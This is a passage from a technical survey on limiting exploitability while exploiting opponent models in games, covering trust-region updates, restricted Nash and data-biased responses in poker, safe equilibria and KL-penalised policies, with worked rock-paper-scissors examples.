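The resulting algorithm taught simulated robots to swim, hop and walk. A version with a fixed penalty coefficient never learned to hop or walk forwards. Schulman and colleagues could compare the average with the maximum only on cart-pole, a simple balancing task, where using the maximum slowed learning somewhat but gave otherwise similar results. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later supplied some of the missing theory by showing that, in a fixed environment, a limit on the average bounds how much a single update can lower the return. The bound depends on δ and no longer rules out a drop entirely. Against an opponent, the average also has the gap described in the previous section, since a new opponent can force states that hardly ever came up in training.

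### When the opponent changes too

An opponent who never changes strategy is part of the environment, so J(π) is u(π, σ) for a fixed σ and the theory applies in full. But steady improvement against a fixed opponent moves the policy towards the best response to that opponent, so a more effective algorithm is likely to produce a more exploitable policy.

The penalty covers errors about which states will come up, but neither bound has a term for the chance that the opponent will switch strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, each round is a single decision with no later states, so γ is 0 and the penalty disappears from both bounds. If the opponent plays rock half the time, Kakade and Langford's inequality then allows α = 1, a jump straight to always playing paper.

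Small steps don't restore the guarantee if the opponent is also changing its policy. Suppose the learner has already moved 10% of the way from uniform play to paper, and earns 0.025 a round against an opponent who plays rock 50%, paper 25% and scissors 25%. Moving 10% of the remaining way to paper would raise this to 0.0475 if the opponent's policy stayed fixed. But at the same time, the opponent moves 10% of the way to scissors, the best response to the learner's current policy. The learner ends up with about 0.024, slightly less than before, although each player's update would have improved its result against the other's old policy.

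Wen, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Multi-Agent Trust Region Optimization*, derived the bound for this situation. If the two players' policies move by total variations of at most α₁ and α₂ in any state, the penalty becomes

(4γε/(1 − γ)²) × (α₁ + α₂ − α₁α₂)²

For equal small steps, this penalty is about four times the single-agent penalty. The estimated gain, from which the bound subtracts the penalty, is a more serious problem. It now depends on both players' new policies and can be negative, as in the example, where the penalty is still zero. The learner can't make the gain positive by choosing its own update well, because the opponent chooses the other policy.

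Algorithms without this guarantee may still do well in games. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, measured exact exploitability in five large games over more than 7,000 training runs. Methods designed for such games did not outperform generic ones such as PPO, a simpler successor to trust region policy optimisation that clips the ratio between new and old action probabilities. This is good evidence about learning a strong policy from scratch by self-play, where the opponent improves alongside the learner, but much weaker evidence about a learner that starts from a safe policy and adapts to one weak opponent.

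### How small steps add up

Even if the opponent's strategy never changes during training, limiting the size of each update doesn't limit the total change in the learner's policy. The table follows a learner that starts from the uniform baseline in rock-paper-scissors and, at each update, moves 10% of the remaining distance toward always playing paper. The gain is the learner's payoff per round against the opponent who plays rock half the time.

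| Updates | Probability of paper | KL divergence from previous policy | KL divergence from baseline | Gain if the model is right | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.0097 | 0.0097 | 0.025 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.0039 | 0.155 | 0.102 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.0018 | 0.395 | 0.163 | 0.65 |
| 22 | 0.93 | 0.0004 | 0.81 | 0.225 | 0.90 |
| 44 | 0.99 | 0.00004 | 1.06 | 0.248 | 0.99 |

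Every update stays within the limit of 0.01 that Schulman and colleagues used and raises the return, as the theory guarantees. Exploitability also rises with each update and approaches 1. Nothing in the training record would look wrong, because the learner's measured results keep improving and its steps keep shrinking.

Adding up the KL divergences of the separate updates would not reveal the problem either, because the total stays below 0.06 however long training lasts, while the divergence from the baseline approaches 1.10. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance moved, so splitting a long move into many short ones makes the sum much smaller. A designer who put 0.06 into the bound U√(2B) from the previous section would expect to lose at most 0.35 a round, about a third of the actual loss.

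The correct way to use that bound is to apply it to each update and add the results. With a limit of 0.01, each update can raise exploitability by at most 0.141, so after eight updates the total exceeds 1 and the bound no longer guarantees anything. Real training runs are far longer; Schulman and colleagues, for example, used 500 updates for each Atari game.

A limit of 0.01 on the divergence from the uniform baseline itself would keep exploitability below 0.142 after any number of updates. The learner in the table would have to stop after its first update, with a gain of 0.025. A learner tied to a fixed baseline can't move far from it, even if the baseline is bad, whereas a learner that measures each step from its previous policy can start with random actions and learn to walk. A learner can also use both limits, one to keep each update reliable and the other to keep the final policy safe.

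### Taking the other player's update into account

Wen and colleagues tried to fix the update itself. In their method, each agent first computes an ordinary trust-region update against the other's current policy. The method then sets up a small game in which each agent chooses between its current and updated policies, and estimates the four pairs of payoffs from data already collected. It finds a Nash equilibrium of this game and mixes each agent's two policies in the equilibrium proportions. Finally, each agent takes a step towards the best response to the other's mixture.

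Wen and colleagues describe their result as a monotonic improvement guarantee for multi-agent settings, but in a zero-sum game the players' returns can't all rise. They prove something weaker, a lower bound on the change in each agent's payoff. The bound has a smaller penalty than the one for independent updates, but its estimated gain term can still be negative. They also show that the mixed policies form a "weak stable fixed point" of the game restricted to policies between the old and the updated ones. At such a point both agents' payoff gradients are zero, and the point isn't a strict minimum. In fully competitive games it is a saddle point. They separately prove that the whole method converges to a stable fixed point if it starts close enough, the payoffs are smooth and the steps are sufficiently small. None of these results bounds exploitability.

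In the example where both players moved, the small game would not have kept the learner at its old policy. The new policy earns the learner 0.0475 rather than 0.025 if the opponent stays, and about 0.024 rather than 0.0125 if the opponent moves. The opponent also does better by moving, whichever policy the learner uses. Both therefore move at equilibrium, and the learner's return still falls from 0.025 to about 0.024.

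The method reduced cycling in tests. On 1,000 random two-by-two games in which the players' best responses cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, it converged in 84.6% of cases, compared with 78.0% for plain gradient learning, and needed fewer steps. In the video game Pong, its agents beat independently trained ones in most pairings of saved versions, though nobody trained a new opponent specifically to beat them. The method also requires access to the other agents' policies during training, which a designer has in self-play but would not get from a hostile opponent.

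### When all agents share one reward

Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that performance never falls, but only for teams whose members all receive the same reward. Even in such teams, simultaneous updates can lower the reward. In their example, two agents each choose a random number around an adjustable mean, and the team's reward is the product of the two numbers. The means start at −0.25 and 0.25, so the expected reward is −0.0625. Either agent can raise it by moving its own mean across zero while the other stays put. With a KL limit of 0.5, each mean can move by up to 1. If both agents move theirs by 1 at once, the means become 0.75 and −0.75, and the expected reward drops to −0.5625.

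Kuba and colleagues update the agents one at a time, in random order, and each agent takes account of the updates before its own. Once the first agent is at 0.75, the second does best to move up to 1.25, and the expected reward rises to about 0.94. In general, the team's advantage is a sum of one term for each agent, given what the earlier agents have done. Any agent can make its own term, net of the KL penalty, equal to zero by keeping its current policy, so the sum need never be negative and the expected reward never falls. They also show that the policies the method settles on are Nash equilibria.

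The argument fails when rewards are opposed, because an opponent who updates second, knowing the learner's update, picks the update that lowers the learner's return most. The practical algorithms also rely on approximations, such as a limit on the average KL divergence, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover them even for teams. For the cooperative problem, *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (2026) proves convergence to an approximate equilibrium but leaves open whether such methods can find the best joint policy.

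### Evaluating each step against the worst opponent

If the designer knows the rules of the game and all its probabilities, the algorithm can compute an opponent's reply without first encountering it in play. *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs* (Badger, Huang and Petrik, 2026) examines such methods for Markov games and for robust decision processes, in which an imagined adversary picks the transition probabilities from a limited set. Extending policy iteration beyond the single-agent case is surprisingly hard.

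The Hoffman–Karp algorithm evaluates each new policy against the adversary's best response to it. It converges but must solve a whole decision problem for the adversary in every round. Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak proposed a faster method in 1969. It solves a small matrix game in every state to update both players' policies, then evaluates the pair with both held fixed. The method can cycle forever among poor policies because it evaluates each new policy as if the adversary will not respond to it.

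In 1991, Filar and Tolwinski published a correction that shortens each step until a measure of error falls, along with a proof that the corrected algorithm always converges. Badger and colleagues found that the proof is wrong. In their three-state counterexample, only the adversary has a choice. Its two actions in the first state give the learner the same immediate loss, but one leads to a permanent reward and the other to a permanent penalty. Starting from values of zero, the algorithm visits only suboptimal policies and then searches forever for an acceptable step size. Shorter steps do not help because the error measure has a kink at the starting point, where the adversary's preferred action changes.

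The new algorithm keeps the fast update but checks it using the Bellman residual, which measures how much the estimated values would change if both players reconsidered their next move. The residual must shrink by at least a factor of γ in each round, apart from a small numerical tolerance. If the fast update fails this test, the algorithm corrects it or replaces it with a step of value iteration, which is slow but always reduces the residual. A small residual means that both policies are close to equilibrium. On large Markov games, the median run took 2.3 seconds, compared with 253 seconds for value iteration alone. The older fast method had an equally short median run time, but it got stuck in a cycle on some inventory-management problems.

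These algorithms assume that both players can see the state of the game. *Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye, 2026) applies Kakade and Langford's mixture update to games with hidden information. The method keeps one policy for each player and evaluates it against an opponent who best-responds to it. Using that pessimistic value for the rest of the game, it solves a small zero-sum game at each stage to find a better rule for the current decision, then mixes a fraction of the new rule into the old policy. The convergence guarantee requires, among other conditions, exact solutions of these small games and enough coverage of the situations that can arise. On benchmarks, the method was competitive with established solvers in short games and often reached low exploitability faster in longer ones.

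Evaluating a policy against its best-responding opponent prevents the failure in the table. In rock-paper-scissors, shifting from uniform play towards paper lowers the worst-case value, so the learner never does it. But the learner then averages no more than zero against the opponent who plays rock half the time, because algorithms that evaluate policies this way look for an equilibrium and don't exploit a particular opponent's mistakes.

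## The best reply within a limit on worst-case loss

A limit on KL divergence restrains the learner's losses only indirectly, through a bound that is often too cautious. Improving the worst case at every step restrains them directly, but does not exploit the opponent's mistakes. As a compromise, McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, proposed setting a limit on how exploitable the learner may be, then looking for the policy within that limit that earns the most against the opponent model. This policy can be any distance from the baseline, as long as no opponent can win more than the limit allows.

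### ε-safe best responses

An ε-safe best response is a policy π that solves

maximise u(π, σ̂) subject to min_σ u(π, σ) ≥ v − ε

where σ̂ is the opponent model and v is the value of the game. If ε is zero, only equilibrium policies qualify, and the learner picks whichever does best against the model. If ε is at least the exploitability of the ordinary best response, the limit has no effect. The constraint does not involve σ̂, so a wrong model can cost the learner its gain but cannot push its exploitability above ε.

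In a game with a single decision, this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The opponent always has a best response that does not randomise, so it is enough to check the policy against each of the opponent's actions. In rock-paper-scissors, let x_R, x_P and x_S be the learner's probabilities of rock, paper and scissors. If the model is rock 50%, paper 25% and scissors 25%, the learner expects to earn 0.25(x_P − x_S). The constraints are:

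- against constant rock, x_P − x_S ≥ −ε
- against constant paper, x_S − x_R ≥ −ε
- against constant scissors, x_R − x_P ≥ −ε

Adding the last two inequalities gives x_P − x_S ≤ 2ε, so the gain cannot exceed 0.5ε. For ε up to 1/3, the learner reaches that maximum by playing rock with probability 1/3, paper with 1/3 + ε and scissors with 1/3 − ε. Mixing the uniform baseline with a strategy that always plays paper gains only 0.25ε for the same exploitability.

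| Exploitability allowed | Rock, paper, scissors | Gain if the model is right | Gain from mixing in constant paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 33%, 43%, 23% | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| 0.25 | 33%, 58%, 8% | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| 0.33 | 33%, 67%, 0% | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| 0.50 | 25%, 75%, 0% | 0.1875 | 0.125 |
| 1.00 | 0%, 100%, 0% | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The simple mixture takes probability equally from rock and scissors. But scissors is the worst action against this model, while rock protects the learner from an opponent who switches to scissors. Taking all of it from scissors exposes the learner to two counter-strategies, constant paper and constant scissors, each of which wins ε. An opponent can use only one of them at a time, so the worst-case loss is still ε. Once ε passes 1/3, scissors has no probability left, so the learner must take it from rock. Each further unit of exploitability then brings a gain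 of only 0.125.

Limiting KL divergence does worse here than limiting exploitability. Under the bound U√(2B), guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 a round requires a KL limit of 0.005, and the best policy within that limit gains about 0.020, compared with 0.050 when exploitability is limited to 0.1. The policy in the third row of the table happens to be the quantilizer with q = 1/2. The quantilizer with q = 2/3, which splits play equally between rock and paper, has an exploitability of 0.5 and gains only 0.125.

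An opponent model does not have to supply probabilities. The rock-paper-scissors programs that McCracken and Bowling worked with each recommended a single move, so the linear program maximised the probability of that move within the limit. When the recommended move is paper, the linear program gives exactly the policies in the table.

### Restricted Nash responses

In poker, the opponent has far too many strategies to check one at a time. Johanson and colleagues judged the ε-safe calculation infeasible even for games of moderate size, and proposed a modified game that existing equilibrium algorithms can solve. Before each hand, a weighted coin flip determines whether the opponent must follow the model, which happens with probability p, or can play freely. Only the opponent sees the result. The learner's equilibrium policy in this modified game is called a restricted Nash response.

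*Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes the modified game as two copies of the original below a single chance event. In one copy, chance makes the opponent's moves according to the model, and in the other the opponent moves as usual. The learner can't tell which copy it is in, so it needs one policy for both. It maximises

p × u(π, σ̂) + (1 − p) × min_σ u(π, σ)

The second term is a minimum because the free opponent plays a best response to the learner's policy.

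The learner therefore hedges, as in rock-paper-scissors with p = 0.75. Always playing paper earns 0.25 when the opponent has to follow the model and loses 1 when it is free, for an average of −0.0625. The uniform baseline averages zero. Playing paper two thirds of the time and rock one third earns 0.167 in the first case and loses 0.333 in the second, for an average of about 0.042, which is the best the learner can do. Against that policy, the free opponent does equally well with paper or scissors. At equilibrium it plays paper about 42% of the time and scissors 58%, so the learner gains nothing by shifting between rock and paper.

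At p = 0 the modified game is the original one and the learner plays an equilibrium policy. At p = 1 it plays the ordinary best response. For values in between, another unit of exploitability is worthwhile only if it raises the gain by more than (1 − p)/p. In the example, each unit of exploitability adds 0.5 to the gain until exploitability reaches one third, and 0.125 after that. So the learner stays at the baseline until p reaches 2/3, then jumps to two-thirds paper. It stays there until p reaches 8/9, then jumps to constant paper. Damer and Gini (2017), in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, found the same kind of jump in a five-move variant, though raising ε there changed the policy smoothly.

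Johanson and colleagues proved that every restricted Nash response with p above zero is an ε-safe best response, with ε equal to its own exploitability. A policy that was no more exploitable but earned more against the model would do better when the opponent follows the model and no worse when the opponent is free, so the learner would have chosen it in the modified game. This argument fails at p = 0 because the opponent never has to follow the model. An algorithm may then return one equilibrium policy when another would have earned more against the model.

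Conversely, every best trade-off between gain and exploitability solves the modified game for some p. Mixing two policies averages their gains, and the mixture's exploitability is at most the average of theirs. The curve of best gain against exploitability is therefore concave, so each further unit of exploitability adds no more gain than the last. Where the curve is straight, every point on that stretch is a solution for the same p, and an algorithm may return any of them. To get an exploitability of 0.1 in rock-paper-scissors, a designer would have to set p to exactly 2/3 and then choose among tied policies.

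### Results in Texas hold'em

Johanson and colleagues computed restricted responses to the same seven programs for which they had earlier computed plain best responses. They used a simplified version of limit hold'em with about 6.45 billion states, and each restricted response took less than a day to compute on one processor.

For PsOpti4 and A80, they varied p from 0 to 1 and plotted the response's winnings against the model and its exploitability, both measured in the simplified game. The curves were highly concave, so giving up a little of the maximum winnings removed most of the exploitability. Johanson and Bowling (2009) point out in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* that flipping a coin before each hand to choose between the best response and an equilibrium policy gives only a straight line.

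For a tournament in the full game, Johanson and colleagues chose p separately for each target, so that the response's exploitability in the simplified game was close to 100 thousandths of a small bet per hand. The table uses the same unit. CFR5 is the approximate equilibrium program from the earlier tournament.

| Target | Plain best response against target | Restricted response against target | CFR5 against target | Restricted response's worst result against the eight | Restricted response's average over the eight |
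|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | 85 | 36 | −23 | 43 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | 234 | 123 | −28 | 57 |
| A60 | 2170 | 582 | 93 | −45 | 78 |
| A80 | 1048 | 293 | 41 | −29 | 46 |
| S1239 | 106 | 111 | 70 | −20 | 59 |
| S1399 | 118 | 112 | 68 | −24 | 58 |
| S2298 | 33 | 31 | 17 | −11 | 54 |

Every restricted response won more from its target than CFR5 did, and none lost more than 45 to any program, whereas the plain best responses lost up to 701. The limit barely reduced winnings against the three S programs, which play close to equilibrium, but it eliminated most of the possible winnings against A60 and A80.

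The averages make the restricted responses look better because they include each response's own target. Against the seven programs other than A60, the restricted response to A60 averages 7, compared with 51 for CFR5 and −472 for the plain best response. The other six restricted responses also average less than CFR5 when their own targets are left out. If the opponent doesn't resemble the model, an equilibrium policy is still the better choice.

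A small error in the model does much less damage when the responses are restricted. Against S1239, the plain best response to its near-twin S1399 won about 30% less than the best response to S1239 itself. With restricted responses, the difference is only 6, or about 5%. Johanson and colleagues explain that the hedging forces the learner to concentrate on general weaknesses. The restricted response to S1239 even won slightly more against S1239 than the plain best response did. This is possible because the plain best response was a best response only to a model of S1239 in the simplified game.

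They also tested against opponents that none of the responses targeted. In matches of 1,000 hands, one adaptive program chose among four restricted responses according to its results, and a second chose among four plain best responses in the same way. Against BluffBot and Monash, two competition programs by other developers, the program with restricted responses won more than a near-equilibrium strategy did, while the one with plain best responses did poorly.

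### Trusting the model only where there is evidence

A restricted Nash response relies equally on every part of the opponent model, even though some parts may be based on thousands of observations and others on none. Johanson and Bowling showed how this goes wrong against a program similar to Orange, an overly aggressive but near-equilibrium player that had competed against human professionals. In their simplified game, no policy could win more than 28 from the program.

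They first built a model from a million observed hands. As p increased, the responses kept winning more against the model but began to do markedly worse against the actual program. With fewer than 100,000 hands, increasing p made the responses both more exploitable and less profitable, and they could do worse than an equilibrium policy. Hands in which the program played against itself didn't work either, because they left large parts of the game unobserved. In those parts, the modeled program always called, so the responses were built to exploit mistakes that the actual program did not make.

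Data biased responses fix this by flipping a separate hidden coin at each of the opponent's decision points. At decision point I, the opponent follows the model with probability P(I) and chooses freely otherwise:

σ(I, a) = P(I) × σ̂(I, a) + (1 − P(I)) × σ_free(I, a)

P(I) depends on n, the number of times the learner has seen the opponent act at that point. If n is zero, P(I) is zero, and the learner prepares for the worst opponent instead of assuming a call. The designer also sets a ceiling P_max, which plays the role of p. Johanson and Bowling tried four rules:

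- full confidence, P_max, after one observation
- full confidence after ten observations, and none before that
- confidence that rises in a straight line from zero to P_max over the first ten observations
- confidence of P_max × n/(1 + n), which reaches half of P_max after one observation and 90% after nine

The first rule still led the learner to exploit mistakes that existed only in the model. The other three avoided this even with P_max = 1. With the straight-line rule, the responses were useful with any amount of data, though 100 or 1,000 hands brought very little improvement. Self-play data also became usable.

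The last rule also has a statistical justification. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a set of beliefs about how the opponent acts at each decision point, and updates it with each observation. Suppose the designer does not know which prior to use but wants none to count for more than s observations at any decision point. Johanson and Bowling proved that the data biased response with P(I) = n/(s + n) has the highest expected payoff under the worst such prior, provided the priors treat decision points independently and belong to the Dirichlet family, a standard choice for unknown probabilities. The worst prior has the same effect as an adversary adding s invented observations at each decision point.

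That guarantee is different from ε-safety. The proof for restricted Nash responses assumes that the opponent either follows the model for the whole hand or plays freely for the whole hand. If a separate coin is flipped at each decision and P(I) = 0.9, an opponent who makes four decisions plays freely at all of them only once in 10,000 hands, so the calculation gives little weight to a counter-strategy that needs several unusual moves in a row. A data biased response therefore need not be the best policy for its level of exploitability, and its designer has to measure that exploitability separately.

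### Fewer hands and faster calculation

Early algorithms for restricted responses went through the whole game tree at every iteration. In 2010, Ponsen, Lanctot and de Jong's *MCRNR* replaced this with sampling. Each iteration follows a single sequence of play to the end of the game and updates only the decisions along it. The updates adjust for the probability of sampling that sequence, so they are correct on average. In four small games, the sampled version produced better approximations in less time, especially early in the calculation.

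In hold'em, Ponsen and colleagues built opponent models from only about 20,000 observed hands. To fill the gaps, they trained a decision tree to predict the opponent's actions from five simple features, such as the size of the bets so far. With p fixed at 0.75, the response won 369 thousandths of a bet per hand from the program Poki, while an approximate equilibrium policy won 59. The response needed 200 million sampled iterations, compared with 5.4 billion for the equilibrium policy. Against Sparbot, the commercial version of PsOpti4, the response lost 39 and the equilibrium policy lost 91, but the difference was too small to be significant. These average winnings show that the method exploits a weak program quickly, but they don't measure how much a hostile opponent could win back.

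### Choosing p for a given limit

*Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling* (2014) treats p as a measure of confidence in the model. But the same p can produce very different exploitabilities, and the designer learns the exploitability only after solving the modified game. In rock-paper-scissors, a p of 0.6 leads to zero exploitability and a p of 0.9 leads to the maximum.

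Li and Huang measured this in Leduc hold'em, using the version of the method that flips a coin at every decision point. With p = 0.5 and an exact model of an opponent that called far too often, the method had 46% of the gain and 6% of the exploitability of the best response. Against an opponent much closer to equilibrium, almost no gain was available at an exploitability below 0.15 chips a hand. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021), which adapts the method to search that stops before the end of the game, likewise found that exploitability could exceed the gain when the opponent was close to optimal.

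With models learned during play, Li and Huang compared several fixed values of p against six opponents:

| p | Average gain, chips a hand | Highest exploitability, chips a hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.122 | 0.062 |
| 0.5 | 0.155 | 0.143 |
| 0.7 | 0.235 | 0.248 |

A designer with a limit of 0.15 could use p = 0.5 here but not p = 0.7, and could not know this in advance. Li and Huang therefore test each policy before using it. Their program, which also adjusts p as it plays, solves the modified game, computes the exact best response to the resulting policy in the original game, and discards the policy if its exploitability is above the limit. In Leduc, the test takes about 3 milliseconds, while solving the modified game takes 6.6 seconds. Over 240 matches with a limit of 0.15, the highest exploitability was 0.1496. The test does not use the opponent model, so errors in the model cannot invalidate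 it.

The same experiments show that a simple mixture can be highly exploitable in a game with many decisions. Against 24 opponents, playing the full best response to the model on half of the hands and an equilibrium policy on the rest gained 0.227 chips a hand, with an exploitability of up to 2.04. Solving the modified game with p = 0.5 gained nearly as much, 0.193, and exploitability never exceeded 0.143.

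### Exploitability in simplified and real games

Li and Huang's test requires a complete search of the game. In limit hold'em, researchers long had to measure exploitability in a simplified game that treated similar cards as identical for both players. A real opponent can tell those cards apart and exploit the differences.

Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, made it practical to measure exploitability in the real game. Bard, Johanson and Bowling (2014), in *Asymmetric Abstractions for Adversarial Settings*, then did this for restricted and data biased responses for the first time. They used simplified games that sort the possible cards into 5, 8 or 12 classes in each betting round. An equilibrium policy has an exploitability of about zero in its own simplified game, but in the real game a best-responding opponent could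 win 317, 313 and 289 thousandths of a big blind per hand from the three equilibrium policies. (In limit hold'em a big blind equals a small bet.) The 2007 experiments also used five classes, so we can infer little from their limit of about 100 about how much those responses could have lost in the real game.

The designer can reduce this error by choosing separate simplifications for the two players. Bard and colleagues computed restricted responses to an opponent that overvalued winning the pot. Letting the free opponent distinguish 12 classes instead of 8 made the responses less exploitable for the same winnings. Letting the learner distinguish more classes increased both its winnings and its exploitability, because it had more ways to take advantage of distinctions that the simulated opponent could not make.

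In theory, p = 0 gives the lowest exploitability in the simplified game. But in some of their results from the real game, responses that gave some weight to the opponent model were less exploitable than the p = 0 policy. This effect was stronger for data biased responses than for restricted ones. A designer may therefore be able to exploit an opponent while keeping the worst case no worse than with an ordinary approximate equilibrium policy. However, that policy is already heavily exploitable, and the only way to know whether a particular response is less exploitable is to measure it in the real game.

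Solving the game against an opponent that sees every card distinction reduces worst-case loss far more. When the learner had 12 classes, this cut the equilibrium policy's exploitability from 289 to 87. But against other equilibrium policies, the safer policy lost an average of 12, while the ordinary 12-class policy won an average of 16.

### Opponents with goals of their own

Everything so far assumes that whatever helps the opponent hurts the learner equally. In other games, an opponent may have to harm itself to hurt the learner as much as possible, and a learner that prepares only for such an opponent can be more cautious than it needs to be. In *Safe Equilibrium*, Ganzfried (2022) instead assumes that the opponent plays whatever hurts the learner most with probability m, and otherwise plays a best response for its own benefit. The learner plays a best response to this combination. (Ganzfried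 writes ε for m, but it is a probability, not a limit on loss.) In a two-player zero-sum game, the opponent's two aims are the same, so a safe equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head for a single-lane bridge, and each can swerve or go straight. If both swerve, both get 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, both get −10. In the equilibrium where both randomise, each driver swerves 90% of the time, while the policy with the best worst case always swerves. For m up to 0.1, the equilibrium policy is also a safe equilibrium policy, because the self-interested part of the opponent's play can go straight less often and keep the opponent's overall rate of going straight at 10%. Above 0.1, the opponent goes straight more than 10% of the time even if the self-interested part always swerves, so the learner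 should always swerve.

The answer can also be a policy other than the equilibrium policy or the one with the best worst case. In a game where a defender guards one of three targets, Ganzfried finds that the equilibrium policy is right for m up to 0.314 and the policy with the best worst case is right from 0.569 upwards. For m between these values, the defender should guard the targets with probabilities of about 0.44, 0.37 and 0.19.

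A designer who has an opponent model can use it to replace the hurtful strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, this gives a restricted Nash response with p = m, so Ganzfried's concept extends that method to games with more players or partly shared interests. A safe equilibrium always exists, but it weights the worst case by its assumed probability and does not cap the loss.

It is also hard to compute. Ganzfried proves that computing it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general two-player game, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. The exact method took an average of 3.8 seconds for two players with 25 actions each, but 469 seconds for three players with five each. An approximate method took 0.026 seconds with 25 actions, with average errors of 0.04 to 0.05 in games whose payoffs ranged from 0 to 1.

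Even if the hard cap is kept, it may not restrict the learner in such games. Damer and Gini describe an opponent with a punishing move that gives the learner the same bad result whatever the learner does. That result is then the best payoff the learner can guarantee, so every policy satisfies the limit, even with ε = 0. The learner therefore plays the full best response to its model and has no protection against an opponent who departs from the model out of self-interest.

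Damer and Gini combine the cap with a weight w, the probability that the opponent follows the prediction. Otherwise, the opponent sees the learner's policy and plays the response that is best for itself. They tested this in a five-move version of rock-paper-scissors, in which some pairs of moves also add 0.5 to both players' payoffs and others subtract 0.5. Suppose the prediction is rock and the cap is loose enough to have no effect. When w is above 0.6, the learner always plays the best response to rock, which earns 1.5 if the prediction is right and loses 0.5 to a selfish opponent. When w is below 0.6, it mixes two moves and earns 0.7 in both cases, provided that the selfish opponent chooses rock when rock and paper are equally good for it.

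## Penalising divergence from a fixed baseline

To find an ε-safe best response, a learner must work out what its worst opponent would do. A KL penalty avoids that calculation. The learner instead pays a charge for leaving the baseline, and maximises

u(π, σ̂) − λ KL(π, π₀)

where σ̂ is the opponent model and λ is the price of each nat of divergence. A large λ holds the learner near the baseline, and a small one lets it approach the best response to the model. The optimal policy has a short formula, which helps to explain why the method is so common. But exploitability does not appear in the objective, so a designer who wants to know it has to measure it.

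### The exponential tilt

Take a single decision, and let Q(a) be the expected payoff of action a against the model. The best policy multiplies each baseline probability by an exponential factor and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

π*(a) = π₀(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z, with Z = Σ_a π₀(a) exp(Q(a)/λ)

To check this, solve the formula for Q(a), which gives λ ln(π*(a)/π₀(a)) + λ ln Z, and substitute that into the objective. For any policy π, the objective becomes

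λ ln Z − λ KL(π, π*)

KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so π* is the unique optimum, where the objective equals λ ln Z.

The tilted policy never takes an action that the baseline never takes. It also never excludes an action that the baseline does take, whereas a quantilizer excludes the worst ones.

In a game with many decisions, the learner works backwards from the end, so Q(a) includes the value of later situations. Brekelmans and colleagues show that the same formula holds in each situation. The value of a situation is λ ln Z, which accounts for the penalties still to come.

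In the rock-paper-scissors example, the action values are 0 for rock, 0.25 for paper and −0.25 for scissors. With λ = 1.45 and a uniform baseline, the three factors are 1, 1.188 and 0.842. The learner therefore plays rock 33.0% of the time, paper 39.2% and scissors 27.8%. It gains 0.029 a round if the model is right and loses 0.062 a round to an opponent who always plays scissors.

| Policy | Rock, paper, scissors | KL divergence | Gain if the model is right | Exploitability |
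|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, λ = 1.45 | 33.0%, 39.2%, 27.8% | 0.0098 | 0.029 | 0.062 |
| 90% uniform, 10% constant paper | 30.0%, 40.0%, 30.0% | 0.0097 | 0.025 | 0.100 |
| Probability moved from scissors to paper | 33.3%, 39.0%, 27.6% | 0.0098 | 0.028 | 0.057 |
| Probability moved from rock to paper | 27.6%, 39.0%, 33.3% | 0.0098 | 0.014 | 0.114 |

All four policies have almost the same KL divergence from the baseline, yet the last is twice as exploitable as the third and gains half as much. KL divergence therefore sets an upper limit on exploitability, here 0.14 by the bound U√(2B), but does not determine it.

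The tilt does well in this comparison because the action it cuts most, scissors, happens to be the one the learner can most safely give up. The penalty doesn't distinguish between losing rock, which protects against scissors, and losing scissors. If the model had ranked scissors second and rock last, the tilt would have cut rock most.

### What λ controls

The next table lists the penalised policy's gain at different values of λ, alongside the gain of an ε-safe best response, which is the largest available at the same exploitability.

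| λ | Rock, paper, scissors | KL divergence | Gain | Exploitability | Best gain at that exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.45 | 33%, 39%, 28% | 0.0098 | 0.029 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| 0.5 | 31%, 51%, 19% | 0.078 | 0.080 | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| 0.25 | 24%, 67%, 9% | 0.27 | 0.144 | 0.421 | 0.178 |
| 0.1 | 8%, 92%, 1% | 0.79 | 0.228 | 0.843 | 0.230 |

With the penalty, the learner misses about a fifth of the possible gain in the middle rows and much less at either end. This shortfall is modest for a method that ignores the worst case. The difficulty is choosing λ in advance, because the objective does not determine which value corresponds to an acceptable loss.

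A penalty also differs from a KL limit when the opponent model changes. Suppose the opponent plays only rock for a while, and the learner updates its model to predict rock every time. The action values become 0, 1 and −1, four times as large as before. With λ still at 1.45, the learner now plays paper 57% of the time. Its KL divergence rises from 0.0098 to 0.14 and its exploitability from 0.062 to 0.28. A KL limit of 0.0098 would have left the policy unchanged, because the learner would in effect have raised λ to 5.8. An opponent can therefore draw a penalised learner away from its baseline by appearing easy to beat.

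Because payoffs are bounded, there is still a limit on how far the tilt can move the policy from the baseline. If R is the difference between the highest and lowest action values, the KL divergence of the tilt is at most R²/(8λ²). By the bound from the earlier section, a single decision can then lose at most UR/(2λ) relative to the baseline. R can't exceed 2U, so the loss can't exceed U²/λ, whatever the model predicts. In rock-paper-scissors, using this bound to guarantee a loss of at most 0.1 a round requires λ = 10. Against the original model, the learner then gains only 0.004 a round, about a twelfth of what an ε-safe best response gains with the same guarantee.

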